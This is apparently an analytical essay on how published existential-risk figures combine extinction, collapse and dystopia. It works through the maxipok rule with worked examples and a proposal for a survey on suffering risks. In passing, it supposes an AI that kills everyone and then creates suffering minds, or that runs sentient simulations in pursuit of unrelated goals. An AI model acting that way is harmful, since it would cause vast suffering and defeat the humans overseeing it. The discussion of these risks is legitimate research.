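| Persuasion tournament, catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | Dystopias that arrive with fewer deaths | 4% |
| Metaculus, extinction | Extinction | Every future that people survive | 4% |
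| Bensinger, AI not doing what people intended | Value drastically less than it could have been | Dystopias that the people deploying AI intended | 10% or more |
| Clarke and colleagues, catastrophe due to AI | Existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense | Suffering that leaves most of humanity's potential intact | 15% |

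## Calculating what an estimate leaves out

A lost-potential estimate adds together the probabilities of several outcomes. Writing out the sum makes it easier to see which of them a published figure covers:

P(existential catastrophe) = E + C + B + M

- E is the probability of extinction.
- C is the probability of unrecoverable collapse.
- B is the probability of a dystopia that is better than extinction, such as the bearable dystopia.
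- M is the probability of a dystopia that is worse than extinction, such as the miserable dystopia.

Adding the probabilities of different outcomes gives the correct total only if no future counts as more than one of them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use three similar endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment) and note that they may overlap. Suppose a forecaster puts 5% on a permanent collapse this century and 4% on extinction, and expects half of the extinctions to follow a collapse. Adding the figures gives 9%, but the correct total is 7%, because the 2% chance of a collapse followed by extinction is counted twice. Classifying each future by its state at the end of the century avoids this.

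The sum excludes suffering catastrophes that leave most of humanity's potential intact. The mixed future is one such catastrophe if suffering and happiness have equal weight. A forecaster who reports an existential risk of 10% has counted these futures in the other 90%, together with the best ones. Ignoranceprior and colleagues pick out the s-risks among existential risks, but subdividing the 10% in this way still leaves out the suffering catastrophes in the 90%.

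Published figures often cover only part of the sum. Aird's (2020) database includes estimates by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong for "infinite impact", meaning that civilization collapses and never recovers or that all human life ends (E + C). Pamlin and Armstrong also discuss bad global governance, the danger most likely to lead to B or M, but they believe nobody can quantify its chance of having an infinite impact.

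Averages are even harder to break down. The database gives a mean total risk of 18.2% per century, calculated from eight estimates. Four are for extinction, two are for existential risk, one is Martin Rees's estimate of the odds that our present civilization will survive the century, and one is for "global catastrophic risk". Aird warns that the estimates in each group are mostly not of exactly the same thing. The 18.2% can't be broken down into E, C, B and M because the eight forecasters weren't estimating the same sum.

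### Which inferences hold

A person's estimate of extinction risk is a lower bound on their estimate of the risk that humanity loses its potential, if both estimates cover the same period and use the same meaning of "humanity".

Without the first condition, either figure can be the higher one. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction before 2100. That is higher than Ord's one in six for all kinds of existential catastrophe combined, because the participants were more pessimistic than Ord.

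The period an estimate covers matters just as much. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or more. If the risk is the same in each century, 30% over five centuries is about 6.9% per century, which is compatible with an existential risk of 10% for this century.

The third condition is easy to overlook. Sienicki and Sienicki define human extinction as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. Suppose a forecaster gives that event a probability of 8%, with 5 percentage points assigned to outcomes in which good successors have taken humanity's place. Those outcomes may not be catastrophes, so the forecaster could consistently report an existential risk of 3%.

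If all three conditions hold, subtraction also works. Someone who puts existential risk at 10% and extinction at 6% has 4% left for collapse and dystopia, so M is between 0% and 4%. The total chance of a future worse than extinction is guaranteed to be at most 4% only if no collapse or extinction is worse than painless extinction. If an AI might kill everyone and then create suffering minds, some of the 6% also counts towards that total.

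Neither figure sets an upper or lower limit on the probability of a suffering catastrophe. One person might expect a 10% chance of painless extinction and otherwise a future with little suffering, which makes the chance of a suffering catastrophe roughly zero. Another might also put extinction at 10% but be sure that any surviving civilization will become the mixed future, which makes the chance of a suffering catastrophe 90%. If suffering and happiness have equal weight, both would report an existential risk of 10%.

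### Two forecasters who agree on 10%

Ines and Tomas both put existential risk at 10%, and both value a future without a catastrophe at 1. Ines puts all ten points on extinction. Tomas puts nine on extinction and one on a future worth −20. Their expected values are:

Ines: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90

Tomas: 0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × (−20) = 0.70

Compared with a guaranteed good future, Ines expects to lose 0.10 and Tomas expects to lose 0.30. Of Tomas's loss, 0.21 comes from the 1% probability he gives the worst future.

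The −20 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. Tomas's expected value would be zero with −90, and about −99 with Moorhouse and MacAskill's −10,000.

Estimates of lost expected value include such futures but don't show them separately. In 2019, according to Aird's database, Paul Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, though he called this "kind of a random number". On the scale used here, a 10% chance of a future worth 0 would cause that loss, and so would a 1% chance of a future worth −9, because 0.01 × (1 + 9) = 0.10.

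Ines and Tomas should also disagree about how much preventing extinction is worth. The Foundational Research Institute observes that disaster shelters may save humanity without changing how the future then goes. Suppose shelters remove one percentage point of extinction risk, and the survivors have the same prospects as humanity would have after surviving any other way. For Ines, survival always leads to the good future, so the shelters add 0.01. For Tomas, survival has an average value of 0.70 / 0.91, or about 0.77, so they add only 0.0077. If he valued the worst future at less than −90, the shelters would do harm by his numbers.

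### What this does to maxipok

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He proposed it as a rule of thumb for people who want to do good impartially. Ines and Tomas both put the chance of an OK outcome at 90%, so their forecasts rank equally under the rule.

The rule can also favour a harmful policy. A world authority strong enough to stop terrorists from releasing engineered pathogens might itself become a permanent tyranny. Suppose it lowers the risk of extinction by three percentage points and raises the risk of the future worth −20 by one percentage point.

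| Forecast | Extinction | Future worth −20 | Existential risk | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, without the authority | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Ines, with the authority | 7% | 1% | 8% | 0.72 |
| Tomas, without the authority | 9% | 1% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Tomas, with the authority | 6% | 2% | 8% | 0.52 |

Existential risk falls by a fifth for both, so maxipok favours the authority. But both lose 0.18 in expected value. In general, if the worst future is worth −x, each point added to its probability cancels out the benefit of removing 1 + x points of extinction risk. With x at 20, the authority raises expected value only if it removes more than 21 points of extinction risk for every point it adds to the probability of the worst future.

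Forethought objects to maxipok with a milder case, in which a strong world government removes a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but makes civilization more authoritarian and less diverse, which lowers the value of the future by 5%. If surviving without this government is worth 1, the government lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because it raises the chance of an OK outcome from 99% to 100%.

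To analyse such cases, Forethought splits the effect of an action in two. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids one. An action that changes them from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ has the effect

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

Forethought calls the first part existential impact and the second trajectory impact. For the world government, the existential impact is 0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, which add up to −0.04.

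This formula gives the wrong answer for the policy in the table. P rises from 0.90 to 0.92 and K stays at 1, so the effect appears to be +0.02, although the true change is −0.18. The formula leaves out the difference because it measures value relative to a guaranteed catastrophe, as if every catastrophe were equally bad. A third part would correct it. If L is the average value of the future given a catastrophe, the missing part is

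(1 − P₁) × L₁ − (1 − P₀) × L₀.

For Tomas, the authority lowers L from −2 to −5, so the third part is 0.08 × (−5) − 0.10 × (−2) = −0.20. Adding this to +0.02 gives −0.18. So an action can have a positive existential impact and no trajectory impact but still make the future much worse in expectation.

Forethought's *Against Maxipok* traces the rule to an assumption it calls Dichotomy, that futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. The longer paper adds that differences within each group must be small compared with the gap between them. This condition fails for Ines and Tomas because extinction is only 1 below the good future, while the worst future is 20 below extinction. Most of Forethought's arguments against Dichotomy concern futures that are partly good, but the rule is also unreliable when some catastrophes are far worse than others.

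Maxipok still works when a policy reduces every kind of catastrophe in the same proportion. If Tomas could halve both risks, the expected value would rise from 0.70 to 0.85. Some real measures may come close to this, since the Foundational Research Institute thinks some technical AI safety work reduces both extinction risk and s-risk. But evaluating a policy that lowers the risk of one catastrophe and raises the risk of another requires separate estimates of each.

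### Attempts to estimate the worst futures

Few people have published a probability for a suffering catastrophe or for a future of negative value. The main list of estimates in Aird's database has headings such as AI, nuclear war and climate change, but none for dystopia or suffering. Most existing attempts compare probabilities or calculate values without giving a probability for either outcome.

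In his 2017 talk, Daniel argued that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI, because they require only two technologies that people already have separate reasons to expect, superintelligent AI and artificial minds that can suffer. An AI with some unrelated goal might run simulations containing sentient beings for research, or create worker programs that learn through something like pain. Conflict between powerful agents could also cause suffering that none of them values.

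This argument shows that s-risks need no exotic assumptions, but it doesn't establish how likely they are. Even if artificial minds are possible, people might notice the danger and prevent them from suffering in astronomical numbers. Daniel also changes the comparison during the talk, from extinction caused by AI to existential risks from AI, which is a broader category. The probability implied by either comparison depends on the baseline. If "not much more unlikely" means half as likely, the chance of a suffering catastrophe is 5% for someone who puts extinction from AI at 10%, but 0.19% for someone who accepts the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

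Forethought calculates how likely the worst futures would have to be to outweigh everything else. Suppose a utopia of a hundred billion people is close to the best possible future, but badness has no limit and grows with the resources devoted to it. Humanity could in principle reach about 10^22 star systems. The worst use of all of them would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the utopia is good, so the expected value of survival would be negative if that outcome had a probability above one in 10^22. Forethought presents this as a problem for the view that goodness has a low limit and badness doesn't. It also expects some future actors to try to maximise the bad, though far fewer than will try to maximise the good.

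The threshold isn't an estimate, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish a probability of one in 10^20 from one in 10^24. Daniel denies that concern about s-risks is a version of Pascal's wager, in which hell is so bad that even a minute chance of it should decide what we do. He argues that s-risks are reasonably likely given what we know about technology, but this defence doesn't extend to probabilities as small as one in 10^22.

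Dickens (2016), in *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, put both good and bad futures into a spreadsheet to decide where to donate. For each input, the user enters a range they think has an 80% chance of containing the true value. An early version included only good futures and ranked work on AI safety above animal advocacy. After Dickens added bad futures and some benefits of persuading people to care about animals that he had left out, animal advocacy ranked about twice as valuable as AI safety. Because he made both corrections together, the result doesn't show how much of the change came from the bad futures.

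The model has serious weaknesses for this purpose. Its inputs are one person's judgments. It treats the amounts of good and bad in the future as independent, although, as Dickens points out, both would be larger if humanity colonised more planets. He also assumes that the good minus the bad follows a log-normal distribution, which allows only positive values and so gives no probability to futures in which the bad outweighs the good. Such models are also hard to check. Dickens later found an arithmetic error that had inflated a different result by several orders of magnitude.

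### Questions that would separate the outcomes

A survey could avoid most of these problems by asking respondents to sort futures into groups that don't overlap. Respondents would imagine the world on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2100, and put each possible future under the first description that fits:

1. The world is locked into a future worse than painless extinction, whoever or whatever is alive in it.
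2. Humans have died out, and no morally valuable successors have taken their place.
3. Civilization has collapsed and will never recover.
4. Humanity has permanently lost most of its potential in some other way.
5. None of the above has happened.

The five probabilities must add up to 100%, and the first four add up to existential risk in the lost-potential sense, provided a good future was possible to begin with. Because the worst futures come first, that category includes the miserable dystopia, a collapse whose survivors live in endless misery, and an extinction followed by vast numbers of suffering minds. Ines would answer 0, 10, 0, 0 and 90, and Tomas would answer 1, 9, 0, 0 and 90. The organisers would also have to say how small a chance of escape counts as "locked" or "never".

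In a follow-up question to cover the suffering catastrophes left out of the sum, respondents would estimate, for each of the five groups, the chance that the future contains suffering on an astronomical scale. Suppose Tomas answers 100% for the first group, zero for extinction and 20% for the last group. His probability of a suffering catastrophe is then 1% + 0.2 × 90% = 19%, nearly twice his existential risk, and 18 of those 19 percentage points come from futures that an estimate of existential risk excludes.

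Respondents would also have to say how bad the first group is. The gamble between the best future and the bad one, which defines negative values on the scale used here, would give a number. Forethought describes another gamble that compares bad futures with each other. The solar system is about to become a hell, and a new technology would either end civilization painlessly beforehand or make the hell ten times as large. Someone who thinks a hell ten times the size is ten times as bad should use the technology only if the chance of the painless ending is above 90%. (Forethought prints the condition as a chance below 10%, which is correct for the chance of the larger hell.)

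Critics could object that people can't judge such small probabilities. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Forecasts of an alien invasion in *How likely are various precursors of existential risk* also varied widely. The highest, 0.1%, was 400,000 times the lowest, whereas forecasts of war ranged only from 20% to 40%.

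When estimates vary this widely, the method of averaging matters. If one person puts the probability of the worst future at 1% and another at 0.01%, the arithmetic mean is about 0.5%, while the geometric mean, which the forecast for war used, is 0.1%. If that future is worth −20, it lowers expected value by about 0.10 using the arithmetic mean and 0.02 using the geometric mean.

This is a good reason to distrust precise answers, but a single estimate for all existential catastrophes doesn't solve the problem, since Tomas's 10% already includes his 1%. Respondents may also find it easier to say what share of their existential risk consists of futures worse than extinction. Tomas could answer "a tenth" without thinking about a 1% chance directly. Broad ranges, such as less than a thousandth, a thousandth to a tenth, and more than a tenth, would still separate him from Ines.

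Listing the worst futures could also change respondents' answers. Daniel thinks people underestimate unprecedented events because they can't recall an example, and a description would supply one. The organisers could measure the effect by asking half the respondents for a single total before showing them the list.

People also disagree about which futures are worse than extinction, so two respondents who expect the same events could give different answers to the first question. A survey can reduce this problem by also asking how many beings exist in each future, what fraction of them suffer severely, and whether they can ever escape, so that readers can apply their own values. Suppose a respondent assigns a 4% probability to a permanent version of the mixed future. A reader who gives suffering and happiness equal weight would put that 4% in the fifth group, while one who gives suffering five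 times as much weight as happiness would put it in the first. Disagreements about whether digital minds can suffer would remain.
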